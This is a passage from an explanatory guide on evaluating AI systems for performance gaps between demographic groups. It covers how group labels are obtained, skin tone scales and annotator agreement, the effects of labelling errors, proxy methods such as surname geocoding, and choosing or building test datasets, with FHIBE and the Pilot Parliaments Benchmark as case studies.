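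Payment can encourage people to lie about which group they belong to. FHIBE's data suppliers paid more for people from groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pose as members. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because they suspected that someone else had submitted them. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. When they checked a random 400 of the remaining people, they found photographs of 14 online. An evaluator can reduce the temptation to lie by asking about group membership before revealing which groups are needed or how much members of each are paid.

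**Official records** can be much less accurate for some groups than for others. *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates in the United States* (Arias, Heron and Hakes, 2016) compared death certificates with answers the same people had given in census surveys. The certificates misclassified about 40% of American Indian and Alaska Native people, but only about 3% of Hispanic people. A living person's record may also conflict with their identity, for example if it gives the gender assigned at birth. Evaluators should find out who recorded the label. In a set of police mugshots that Howard and colleagues used, someone other than the person photographed had assigned the race.

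Observers can label people whom the evaluator cannot contact. In an experiment by Barrett and colleagues, each annotator earned $8.50 for rating the skin tone of six images, or about $1.40 per rating. At that price, ten ratings for each of 1,000 people would cost about $14,000. Observers are a reasonable source when the question is how a system treats people who look a certain way, but a poor one for gender identity or ancestry.

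**Inference by a model** is cheap but adds the model's own biases. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two older models that connect images with text. CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit stereotypes, such as men with long hair. BLIP-2 got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". A group labelled "she" by BLIP-2 would therefore leave out many of the people an evaluator wanted to study. FHIBE's terms of use forbid inferring gender, race or ethnicity from its images.

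Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want anyone to evaluate their group, because a dataset that records who belongs to it can itself cause harm. The evaluator also needs a legal basis for holding the labels.

### Missing and multiple answers

People should be able to decline to answer. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), FHIBE offered "Prefer not to say" for pronouns and ancestry subregion. The evaluator should not guess the groups of people who decline, since they have refused permission to record that information. The evaluator should report the number of these people and their error rate separately.

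It also helps to calculate how much the missing answers could change the gap between groups. Suppose a system makes 45 errors on 450 women and 27 on 450 men, a gap of four percentage points. Another 100 people declined to give their gender, and the system made errors on 15 of them. If those 15 were all women and the other 85 were men, the gap would be 7.9 points. If the 15 were all men and the other 85 were women, men would have the higher error rate by 0.6 points. These extremes are unlikely, but the missing answers could account for the whole gap.

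Some people belong to several groups. Xiang and colleagues count them in each one, and count a person who chose only "Africa" in every African subregion. This uses everyone's data, but it makes any gap between overlapping groups look smaller. The usual significance tests also do not apply to overlapping groups, because they assume that no one is in both.

For quotas, dividing each person's count between groups keeps the total correct. Sony AI did this when it checked the diversity of its annotators. An annotator who selected both "she" and "he", or neither, counted as half a person in each group. One who matched six ancestry subregions counted as a sixth of a person in each.

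When people can choose more than one group, it is best to store every answer and calculate each group's results twice, once with everyone who chose that group and once with only those who chose no other. If the results differ, the system may perform differently for people who chose several groups, and they should be evaluated as a separate group if there are enough of them.

### Skin tone scales and instruments

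The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients. Its original four types were designed to describe how easily skin burns and tans, rather than its colour, and the two darkest types came later. Doctors who use the scale as intended ask patients about sunburn, but most computer vision researchers have asked annotators to guess the type from a photograph.

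Even the proper questionnaire is a poor measure of skin tone. Howard and colleagues asked their 345 volunteers to choose one of six descriptions, from "always burns, never tans" to "never burns, deeply pigmented". The answers explained 48% of the variation in skin lightness measured by the colorimeter, while self-reported race explained 72%. Within each racial group, average skin tone differed only slightly between people who chose different descriptions. Howard and colleagues advise against using the scale at all to evaluate computer vision.

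The Monk scale, which has ten colour swatches, is a better choice than the Fitzpatrick scale for judging appearance. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it for a wider range of people, and Google released it in 2022. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes research in which people, particularly those with darker skin, considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than alternative scales. Neither scale fully describes skin colour, since two people whose skin is equally light can differ in hue.

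Instruments measure skin tone more consistently than people do. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, two raters who used the Monk scale on patients in a clinic had a weighted kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three colorimeter readings at the same place on the body had a reliability of 0.98. A colorimeter measures only a small patch of skin, so the evaluator should choose one or two fixed places, such as the cheeks, and record which were used.

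Researchers often convert colour readings into the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness from 0 to 100, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Skin with b* = 15 has an angle of about 34° when L* = 60 and −34° when L* = 40. The formula ignores the red–green part of colour. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, say this leads to systematic errors.

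The camera is the bigger problem with calculating skin tone from ordinary photographs. Howard and colleagues used many photographs of each volunteer, taken in the same building under standard office lighting. The estimated lightness of one person's face varied by 38 or 39 points on average between the darkest and lightest photographs, while the average difference between Black and white volunteers was only 13 points. The correlation between these estimates and colorimeter readings was 0.45, but it rose to 0.92 for photographs taken with one camera in front of a grey background, after correcting for the background's brightness. An evaluator without a colorimeter can therefore get good measurements from photographs taken this way, but not from images found online.

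Skin tone can also change with the seasons, and with lighting and make-up in an image. FHIBE's participants reported their natural skin tone once and their apparent skin tone in each image. Natural skin tone is the better basis for grouping people, because a person's group should not change with the lighting. Apparent skin tone can help explain an error on a particular image.

### How well annotators agree

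Matias and colleagues labelled 42,313 face images of 3,564 people on the Monk skin tone scale. One annotator labelled everyone, and two others labelled 1,000 of those people, 100 at each tone. All three followed a ten-page protocol with instructions not to consider race or lighting. Pairs of annotators chose the same tone for only 38.8% of people, but were within one tone for 88%.

When the evaluator combines tones into ranges, a label that is off by one tone can put a person in the wrong range. FIDO's biometric tests use ranges of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. If 40% of labels are right, 30% are one tone too light and 30% are one tone too dark, then 30% of people with tones 3, 4, 6 or 7 will be in the wrong range. That is 12% of the whole sample if each tone has the same number of people.

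Matias and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.939, which they call excellent. This is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between people rather than disagreement between annotators. It is high partly because the subset covered all ten tones equally. If the subset had covered only tones 4 to 6 and annotators had made errors of the same size, the correlation would have been about 0.55. Evaluators should therefore also report exact agreement and agreement within one tone for each part of the scale.

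Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) compared annotators' skin tone ratings with Monk's own labels in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. Their dataset has 1,515 images of 19 people in various poses and lighting, and Monk approved a reference label for each person. They collected 25 ratings per image, five from trained annotators in each of Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. The median rating was within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance was 0.78 tones in both good and poor light.

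Ratings differed systematically between countries. Schumann and colleagues had seen signs of this in a smaller study with five photographers from India and five from the United States. For one person, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. That study found significant differences for only three images, and chance alone would produce about two, so the larger study is much better evidence, though it could not show why the ratings differed.

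Skin type labels don't always need to come from experts. In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) asked three dermatologists, two groups of crowdworkers and an algorithm based on ITA to estimate Fitzpatrick types for 320 textbook images. The crowds agreed with the dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with each other. The algorithm did significantly worse. In a second set of images, the crowds' labels differed from the experts' mainly on the 9% of images where crowdworkers disagreed most among themselves. An evaluator can save money by sending only such images to experts.

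The experts also need to understand the task. In a pilot by Schumann and colleagues, some dermatologists tried to judge the skin underneath people's clothes, as they would in a medical examination.

The design of the task can also affect skin tone ratings. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people to mark the lightest and darkest plausible tone for each image on a continuous scale. They varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), its order, and whether the image showed a face or a skin condition. Annotators agreed more about faces than about skin conditions. The order of the scale changed how wide a range each person gave. Neither the choice of scale nor the annotators' own skin tone had a significant effect, but about 78% of the annotators were white, so the study had limited power to detect an effect of their skin tone.

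Annotators can agree more closely without producing better labels. Barrett and colleagues suggest that annotators who see a face may use the person's apparent race as a clue, in which case they could all make the same mistake. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, annotators ranked patients in a similar order but consistently chose lighter tones than the patients had chosen for themselves.

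### How many annotators to use

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average rating will be. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the study by Schumann and colleagues, the lowest reliability in any country was 0.82, for images in difficult lighting. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three ratings would raise this to 0.93, five to 0.96 and ten to 0.98. The formula assumes that annotators make independent errors. Adding more annotators from the same country will not remove a tendency they all share, so recruiting from several countries is better.

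Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, if the lighting is poor or the image quality is unknown. Five ratings, one from each region, are enough for good images or when combining ratings across several images of one person. The usual practice is three ratings per image. If the system will be used in one region, they suggest considering annotators from that region, although they have not tested whether this improves the labels.

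Few researchers report disagreement well. Of the 50 papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed its uncertainty and gave the distribution of skin tones.

An evaluator should publish every rating, along with the annotator's region and an anonymous identifier. To find out whether disagreement between annotators affects the result, the evaluator can then recalculate the performance gap several hundred times, each time choosing one rating at random for each person. If the gap ranges from 4 to 6 points, the disagreement hardly matters, but if it ranges from −1 to 8, the labels cannot support a conclusion, however large the sample is.

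### What wrong labels do

Random labelling errors make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have true error rates of 5% and 15%, and 10% of the people in each group have the wrong label. The observed error rates will be:

first group: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%

second group: 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% = 14%

The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, which makes it harder to detect. For 80% power, the evaluator would need 220 people per group with these labels, compared with 141 if the labels were correct.

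The effect is worse for a small group, because even a low rate of mistakes in a large group can put many outsiders into a small one. Suppose the first group has 900 people and the second has 100, with the same true error rates, and 5% of each group are mislabelled:

| Labelled group | From the majority | From the minority | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 855 | 5 | 5.1% |
| Minority | 45 | 95 | 11.8% |

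The labelled minority has 140 members, of whom 45 do not belong there, and the gap falls to about 6.7 points. If the majority had 9,900 people instead of 900, most of the labelled minority would not belong there, and the gap would be only 1.6 points.

If the labelling mistakes are random, the evaluator can correct for them. The true gap is the observed gap divided by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of people in the two labelled groups who don't belong there. In the table, these shares are 5/860 and 45/140, so an observed gap of 6.7 gives a true gap of about 10. The evaluator can estimate a and b by asking a random sample of people from each labelled group how they identify. The confidence interval must be divided by the same number, which widens it, and uncertainty in a and b widens it further.

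This correction fails if the system is more likely to make errors on mislabelled people than on others in their group. The same feature of an image can easily confuse both the annotator and the system. Suppose 1,000 lighter-skinned and 1,000 darker-skinned people each provide one photograph, and 100 photographs from each group are underexposed. The system fails on 40% of the underexposed photographs and 5% of the others, regardless of skin tone, so both groups have an error rate of 8.5%. If annotators mistake the 100 underexposed lighter-skinned people (5% of the sample) for darker-skinned people, the observed error rates will be 5.0% for lighter skin and 11.4% for darker skin, a gap of more than six points created by the labelling errors alone.

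Such mistakes can also reverse a gap. Say a face recognition system fails on 12% of 1,000 women and 10% of 1,000 men. Fifty of the women it fails on have short hair, and annotators label them as men. The observed failure rates will be 7.4% for women and 14.3% for men.

To avoid this, the evaluator should get group labels from a source other than the test images. Self-reports are the best source for gender. For skin tone, the evaluator can use a colorimeter or ask annotators to rate a separate, well-lit photograph of each person.

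Poor measurements can also mislead an evaluator about the cause of a gap. Howard and colleagues simulated face recognition scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender, but not race. They ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to choose the factors that best explained the scores. With colorimeter readings, the procedure selected lightness 97% of the time and race 17% of the time. With lightness estimated from photographs taken by various cameras, it selected lightness only 29% of the time. It selected race nearly every time, because race was a better guide to a person's true skin lightness than the noisy estimates were.

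The labels for correct answers can also be biased by group. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines SkinCon, a set of skin disease images with labels for visible signs. Among patients with the same disease, annotators marked redness much less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked redness on half of the images of light skin, they would mark it on about 15% of the images of dark skin. Raised bumps and scaling showed no such difference. Some redness is harder to see on dark skin, but if annotators are overlooking it, a system that also overlooks it will be marked correct.

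### Estimating a gap without individual labels

When nobody has recorded race, US researchers and regulators often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines the share of people with a surname who belong to each group with the share of each group who live in a neighbourhood:

probability of group ∝ share of surname in group × share of group in neighbourhood

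Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a Black-to-white ratio of 1.2 to 0.6, so a resident with that surname has a 67% chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It works less well for groups whose surnames are not distinctive, people who changed their name when they married, and people with several ancestries.

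The obvious next step is to assign everyone to their most likely group, but this can give a misleading gap. Take two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. Group A makes up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and everyone else belongs to group B. The evaluator sees error rates of 18% in the first neighbourhood and 12% in the second. Three estimates of the gap between A and B are possible:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated gap |
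|---|---|---|
| Assign everyone to the likelier group | 18% − 12% | 6 points |
| Weight each person by the probability of membership | (0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 12%) − (0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 12%) | 3.6 points |
| Regress errors on the probability of membership | (18% − 12%) / (0.8 − 0.2) | 10 points |

Any of these could be wrong. If the system makes errors on 20% of group A and 10% of group B wherever they live, the data will show error rates of 18% in the first neighbourhood and 12% in the second, and the true gap between the groups will be ten points. If everyone in the first neighbourhood has an error rate of 18% and everyone in the second 12%, perhaps because the first has a slow internet connection, the data will look the same but the true gap will be 3.6 points. Assigning people to the likelier group gives a gap of six points in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.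 Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analyse these biases in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

The weighted and regression estimates can serve as lower and upper bounds under two assumptions. Within a neighbourhood, group A must have at least as many errors per person as group B. Within each group, people in areas with more members of group A must have at least as many errors per person as those elsewhere. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used this approach to estimate that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They checked the assumptions using records of North Carolina voters who had reported their race.

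Without such assumptions, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. In the example, all 300 errors could have happened to people in group A, or all to people in group B, so the gap could be anywhere from −30 to 30 points. If each neighbourhood were 98% one group, the same error rates would put the gap between two and ten points. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) derive general bounds of this kind in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

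More data will not narrow these bounds, because they come from not knowing who is in which group. A few hundred self-reports from a random sample of users may be more useful than probabilities for a million. The evaluator can use the self-reports to calculate the gap directly and to check the assumptions.

### Users of language models

Companies that run chatbots seldom know their users' race, and they can't guess it from a face or voice when requests are written. Evaluators have instead used names, dialect and surveys, which measure different things.

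Evaluators can vary a user's name to test whether a model responds differently to a signal of group membership. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers gave ChatGPT identical requests from users with different names, then used a second language model to compare the answers. Fewer than 1% of the name-based differences in answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Human raters agreed with the second model more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but less often on racial ones. The study provides little evidence about users who never give their name. A name can also suggest age, class or religion, so evaluators should use many names for each group.

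Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked them to judge the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical criminal trials. Many Black Americans do not write to chatbots in this dialect, so the result applies to the dialect rather than to all Black Americans.

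Both methods hold the request constant, which makes it easier to identify the cause of a difference. But they miss any gap that arises because groups ask for different things. A model that is bad at explaining immigration law will give immigrants worse answers even if it ignores their names.

Surveys can detect gaps between groups. For PRISM, the dataset used by Kawano and colleagues, 1,500 people rated chatbot responses and answered questions about themselves, so an evaluator can compare satisfaction between self-reported groups. Each person gave about 46 ratings, but a group that makes up 5% of participants has only 75 members, which limits precision however many ratings each member gives. Satisfaction also differs from accuracy, since users may be pleased with a wrong answer.

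A good way to label users by group is to invite a random sample of them to answer a short survey and, with their permission, link the answers to their conversations. This is better than relying on what people reveal in conversation, such as their age or religion. People tend to mention these things when they are relevant to a request, so those conversations will not be typical. For example, a person who mentions being 70 may be asking about medication or a pension.

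For systems that generate images, the evaluator also has to decide whether to group the people who use the system or the people it depicts. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) studies the people depicted, using race classifications and automated measurements of skin tone. A generated person has no identity to report, so perceived race and apparent skin tone are the only labels available.

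## Choosing between existing data and new data

Once an evaluator knows how many people each group needs, which conditions to cover and which labels to record, the next step is to check whether an existing dataset meets these requirements. Reusing a dataset saves time and money, but researchers usually built it for another purpose.

### Judging an existing dataset

The evaluator can judge a dataset in five steps:

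1. Count the people in each group, including intersectional groups. Count people rather than images, and only those who enter the measure's denominator, such as patients who have the disease.
2. Tabulate the groups against the conditions, and look for empty cells and for conditions that occur mostly in one group.
3. Trace each label to its source. Find out who assigned it, what definition they used and how they treated missing answers.
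4. Compare the data with the setting in which people will use the system, including the equipment, the places and the range of ages.
5. Check the licence, the consent of the people in the data, and whether the system's developer could have used the data for training.

The licence is worth reading first because it can rule out a dataset within minutes. Anyone who accepts the terms can download Sony AI's FHIBE for free, but Hutiri and Hoag explain that the terms forbid using it to test tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. An evaluator could not use it to test the British police software described earlier.

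An image's licence doesn't show that the person pictured consented, because the photographer usually chooses the licence and the person may know nothing about it. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other image datasets and found only four whose documentation mentions consent from the people shown. Seven well-known datasets had been withdrawn by their creators, usually without a stated reason, but copies of withdrawn datasets often continue to circulate.

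The evaluator should also find out how the creators selected the data. Barocas and colleagues warn about face datasets that contain only images in which software had detected a face. If that software misses darker faces more often than lighter ones, the dataset leaves out the images it missed, and a test of face recognition on the rest will understate the performance gap between the two groups.

Use in training can distort a comparison as well. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of photographs it saw in training and 12% of new ones, whichever group the person belongs to. If it has seen 60% of the test photographs of group A and 20% of those of group B, the error rates will be:

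group A: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%

group B: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%

The four-point gap comes entirely from the training data. The developer may be able to rule out from its records that the system was trained on the dataset. An outsider can compare the dataset's publication date with the system's training period, or collect some new photographs in the same way and see whether the system does much worse on them.

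### Three datasets that were too small

Before building their own dataset, Buolamwini and Gebru counted the people in two existing ones. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people (about 22) in IJB-A, the US government face recognition benchmark, and 7.4% (about 162 of 2,194) in Adience, a set of photographs for testing age and gender classifiers. Barocas and colleagues swap the two percentages, giving 7.4% for IJB-A and 4.4% for Adience.

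If a classifier misclassified 2 of the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate would run from 2.5% to 27.8%. With 16 errors among the 162 in Adience, the interval would run from 6.2% to 15.4%. Adience could therefore have supported a rough estimate, but distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 20% takes 199 people per group. Neither dataset came with skin type labels, so Buolamwini and Gebru had to add them before they could count these women. IJB-A's creators have since discontinued it.

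Medical datasets have similar problems. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, examined six public datasets of echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). Only one came with a full breakdown of patients by sex, age, and race or ethnicity, and one had no demographic information at all. Feeney and colleagues obtained the missing labels for two of the others from hospital records.

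Tracing these labels to their source revealed several oddities. In the TMED-2 dataset, most of the patients listed as "Other" in an earlier publication were Asian or had no recorded race. The documentation for another dataset, MIMIC-IV-ECHO, describes patients' sex as "genotypical" but does not mention genetic testing. The hospital had also recorded race separately at each admission, and the entries sometimes differed, so Feeney and colleagues used each patient's most frequent entry.

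They then tested a model that grades aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, on TMED-2's three test sets. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each of three grades of disease:

| Group | Scans in TMED-2 | Scans in each test set | 95% interval for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 100–106 | 62.7% to 83.8% |
| Asian | 43 | 6–7 | 33.3% to 100% |
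| Black | 27 | 4–5 | 0% to 100% |
| Latino | 17 | 3–8 | 33.3% to 100% |

The interval for Black patients covers every possible result. The test sets are so small partly because the model's developers used other scans from TMED-2 for training. An evaluator could use all 599 scans to test a model trained on other data, but the 27 scans from Black patients would still be too few.

TMED-2 also fails the check that groups have similar mixes of conditions. No stenosis was present in 18% of the scans from white patients, compared with 41% of those from Black patients. If a model grades scans without stenosis more or less accurately than other scans, its scores could differ between the two groups even if it treats similar patients the same.

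Other datasets in the study have larger groups. MIMIC-IV-ECHO, for example, has 762 Black patients, but its scans have no stenosis labels. At TMED-2's rate of about 4%, a hospital would need nearly 4,800 patients to find 199 who are Black. Feeney and colleagues recommend deliberately recruiting patients from small groups because a larger random sample would add few of them.

### Four sources of data

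If no existing dataset is good enough, the evaluator has to create one. Barocas and colleagues compare reusing a dataset with three ways of creating one: scraping data from the web, taking data from the system's use, and collecting data directly from people.

| Source | Time | Cost | Group coverage | Group labels | Conditions | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Least | Usually low | Often poor for rare and intersectional groups | Often missing | Often unlike real use and unrecorded | Hard to obtain afterwards |
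| Scraped data | More than reuse | Varies | Good if the evaluator chooses sources carefully | Evaluator usually has to add them | Some are easy to hold constant, but few have labels | Rare, and hard to obtain |
| The system's own use | More than reuse | Varies | Matches the users, so rare groups stay small | Often missing | Realistic, but hard to control | Sometimes possible to ask |
| Direct collection | Most | Highest | As planned, if recruitment succeeds | People can report their own | Evaluator can control and record them | Easy to ask for |

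Studying what happened to particular people requires data from the system's own use. Otherwise, such data suits exploratory evaluations. One well-known study used patient records to examine software that picked patients for extra care, and found that the software gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in similar health.

An evaluator can also use such data before a system is deployed, if an organisation already keeps the right records. Before Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided whether to use models that predict risks to children, researchers tested the models on the county's past records.

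Usage records can leave out the people a system serves worst. If a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding someone, that person may stop using it after a day and contribute few recordings. The evaluator should look at how many people in each group stopped using the system, as well as the error rate among those who kept using it.

Collecting data directly is best for a confirmatory evaluation, because the evaluator can choose the groups and the conditions. The data can be collected in a laboratory or where people will use the system. A pilot there also shows what staff do with the system's output, such as whether a guard lets in an employee whom the camera has rejected.

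Combining sources often works better than relying on one. A company could use its records to find out how often customers take photographs in poor light, reuse a public dataset to look for possible gaps, and then limit expensive recruitment to the two or three groups for which it needs a firm answer. The evaluator should still analyse the sources separately. If all the data on one group came from recruits and all the data on another from records, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a difference in results was due to the group or the source.

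### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru built their dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, by scraping parliamentary websites, which publish a portrait of every member. They used these sites because they needed many darker-skinned women and photographs of similar quality. Barocas and colleagues explain that the researchers chose countries whose parliaments had roughly equal numbers of women and men: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin.

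The researchers judged gender from names, titles and the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Of the 1,270 people, about 21% were darker-skinned women, 25% darker-skinned men, 23% lighter-skinned women and 30% lighter-skinned men. These groups were far more even in size than those in IJB-A or Adience, and the researchers assembled them without recruiting anyone.

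Lighting and pose were fairly constant across the official portraits, but the researchers recorded neither. They also did not record age, expression, facial hair, hairstyle, glasses or image resolution. Someone could still add some of these labels, for example by marking who wears glasses, but the dataset would still have no photos taken in poor light.

The choice of countries also caused the link between skin type and image quality described earlier. Adding more countries whose parliaments had both lighter- and darker-skinned members would have weakened the link.

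The members of parliament had not agreed to take part, and scraping their images offered no easy way to ask or pay them. To limit misuse, Buolamwini and Gebru gave access only to researchers with non-commercial purposes. As a result, a company that wants to test its own classifier on this dataset has to rebuild it, and cannot get exactly the same images.

### Why company teams lacked data

Companies have more money than most outside researchers, but their staff have also struggled to find suitable data. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Most of the teams worked on language software, such as text prediction and chatbots. The study describes practice in about 2021, before chatbots were in wide use.

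The practitioners said their companies' privacy rules kept them from collecting the group labels they needed. One said their company had no approved way to collect such data. Some teams lacked experience asking people about race or gender, some had contracts with customers that restricted data collection, and some had no budget for it.

Several teams had therefore used, or were considering using, data from their own colleagues. The practitioners knew this was a poor substitute. One pointed out that it would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". For example, employees of a US technology company would mostly supply English text, while the product might support dozens of languages.

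The lack of data also influenced which groups the teams wanted to study. Some preferred groups for which they already had data, and three of the seven teams that completed the workshops considered how easy a gap would be to fix. One practitioner mentioned speakers of British English, whose problems the team could solve quickly. But British English speakers are probably not the group that text prediction serves worst. An evaluator can avoid this bias by ranking the groups by likely harm before checking what data is available.

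One participant wanted a central team to maintain datasets for the whole company so that each team would not have to solve the same legal and practical problems. However, a shared dataset may not match each product's users. The shortage lasted well beyond 2021. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the leader of the FHIBE project said that people at other companies were all struggling with the problem, but none had built a solution.

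### FHIBE: collecting images with consent

Sony AI set out to build a dataset that any developer could use to test for bias and whose participants had agreed to that use. The dataset's documentation describes in unusual detail what this required.

Sony AI hired commercial data suppliers to recruit participants. According to Hutiri and Hoag, it first compared ten suppliers on price, timing and the diversity of the people they could reach, and searched for complaints or legal action by their workers. Six took part in a small trial. Sony AI chose four after reviewing their security and privacy arrangements, and three of those four supplied the images.

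**Eligibility.** Participants had to be adults with a digital camera or phone from 2011 or later that had at least eight megapixels. They could submit old photographs as well as new ones. All the project materials were in English, so participants had two attempts to pass a test by answering at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. Xiang and colleagues give one example question, which has three answer options. If every question had three options, someone guessing at random would have had about a 45% chance of passing in two attempts, so the test is weak evidence that everybody understood the consent form.

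**Consent.** Suppliers had to tell participants about the pay, the public release of their images, and risks such as deepfakes. Participants then signed a form covering their images and sensitive information. To avoid pressure, Xiang and colleagues banned paying participants to recruit others and told suppliers to give only ordinary technical support to people signing up.

Sony AI used an image-generating model to paint over bystanders and personal details such as number plates in about 10% of the images, and staff checked the results by eye. Xiang and colleagues tested models on the images before and after these changes and found no significant difference in performance.

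Participants can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their pay. Sony AI confirms the person's identity, removes the data within 30 days, publishes a new version and emails users asking them to delete the old one. Where possible, it replaces the image with one of a similar person. Withdrawal cannot undo research or products already based on the data. Because the dataset can change, evaluators should report which version they used and rerun old tests before comparing results across versions.

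Suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to the people in the images was 12 times that minimum. Few other datasets report pay, so it is hard to say whether this is typical.

**Quality checks.** Only 36% of the images that Sony AI received made it into the published dataset:

| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Received from suppliers | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or breaking the project's rules | 6,868 |
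| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed because someone else may have submitted them | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons | About 1,814 |
| Published | 10,318 |

A fifth of the images failed because of paperwork alone. Other reasons, including offensive content, labelling errors and duplicates, account for only about 40 images. Most of the rest were probably surplus images, which Sony AI removed at random from groups that already had enough.

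Checking for stolen photographs was difficult. An automated search found possible matches on the web, but 62% were false alarms, often because two pictures showed the same landmark. A member of staff then checked a random sample of 400 people by hand, searching for images taken in distinctive places, and found the 14 people mentioned earlier. At the same rate, about 57 of the 1,617 people outside the sample would also have had photographs online, although some of them may have submitted the pictures themselves.

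**Cost.** The images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 per image received and $30 per image published. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. The total was roughly $74 per published image, or $383 per person, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, mostly part-time, over two to three years. GeoDE, a dataset that doesn't feature people, cost $1.08 per image.

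In the earlier example, detecting a gap between error rates of 10% and 15% required 286 usable participants per group, with six photographs each. FHIBE's images cost about $156 per published participant, so two such groups would cost about $89,000 before any fixed costs. Staff who collect the data in person could check identities and forms on the spot and might lose far fewer images, but travel and premises would add to the cost.

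### How FHIBE differs from its plan

Sony AI had planned a roughly even spread over 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, with about 206 images in each. The published dataset overrepresents people of African and Asian ancestry and younger people, and underrepresents older people and people with lighter skin. One group defined by age, pronouns and a single ancestry subregion has 1,683 images.

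The table compares where people took the images with the locations in Meta's CCv2 and Google's MIAP. Figures are percentages of images or videos, and those for MIAP are estimates:

| Location | FHIBE | CCv2 | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6 | 49.8 | 14.3 |
| Europe | 4.4 | 0.0 | 36.2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| North America | 6.0 | 7.7 | 42.8 |
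| High-income countries | 11.5 | 7.7 | 87.5 |

Lower-middle-income countries supplied 71.5% of FHIBE's images, and low-income countries only 0.3%. This makes FHIBE valuable for testing systems on people who are mostly missing from web datasets. It is less useful to a company with mainly European customers, since it has only about 450 images from Europe. At six images per person, these would show about 75 people.

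Recruiting through suppliers probably contributed to the skew, because their pools of workers were not spread evenly across the world. Fraud checks made the skew worse, because they disproportionately removed images of people who were already scarce, such as older people. An evaluator with quotas should therefore check for fraud during recruitment, while there is still time to replace the people who fail.

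Everyone recognisable in an image had to sign a consent form, so each image includes only one or two participants, and FHIBE cannot be used to test how well a system finds people in a crowd. At least 70% of each supplier's images had to show the main participant's whole body. FHIBE is less visually varied than datasets from the web, and models tend to do better on it.

It has no images of children either. Xiang told AIhub that including them would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but that children's privacy and rights raised complicated problems. An evaluator whose system will serve teenagers needs another source of images.

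### The law on group labels

The FHIBE project excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, who make up more than a quarter of the US population. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws specifically about biometric data.

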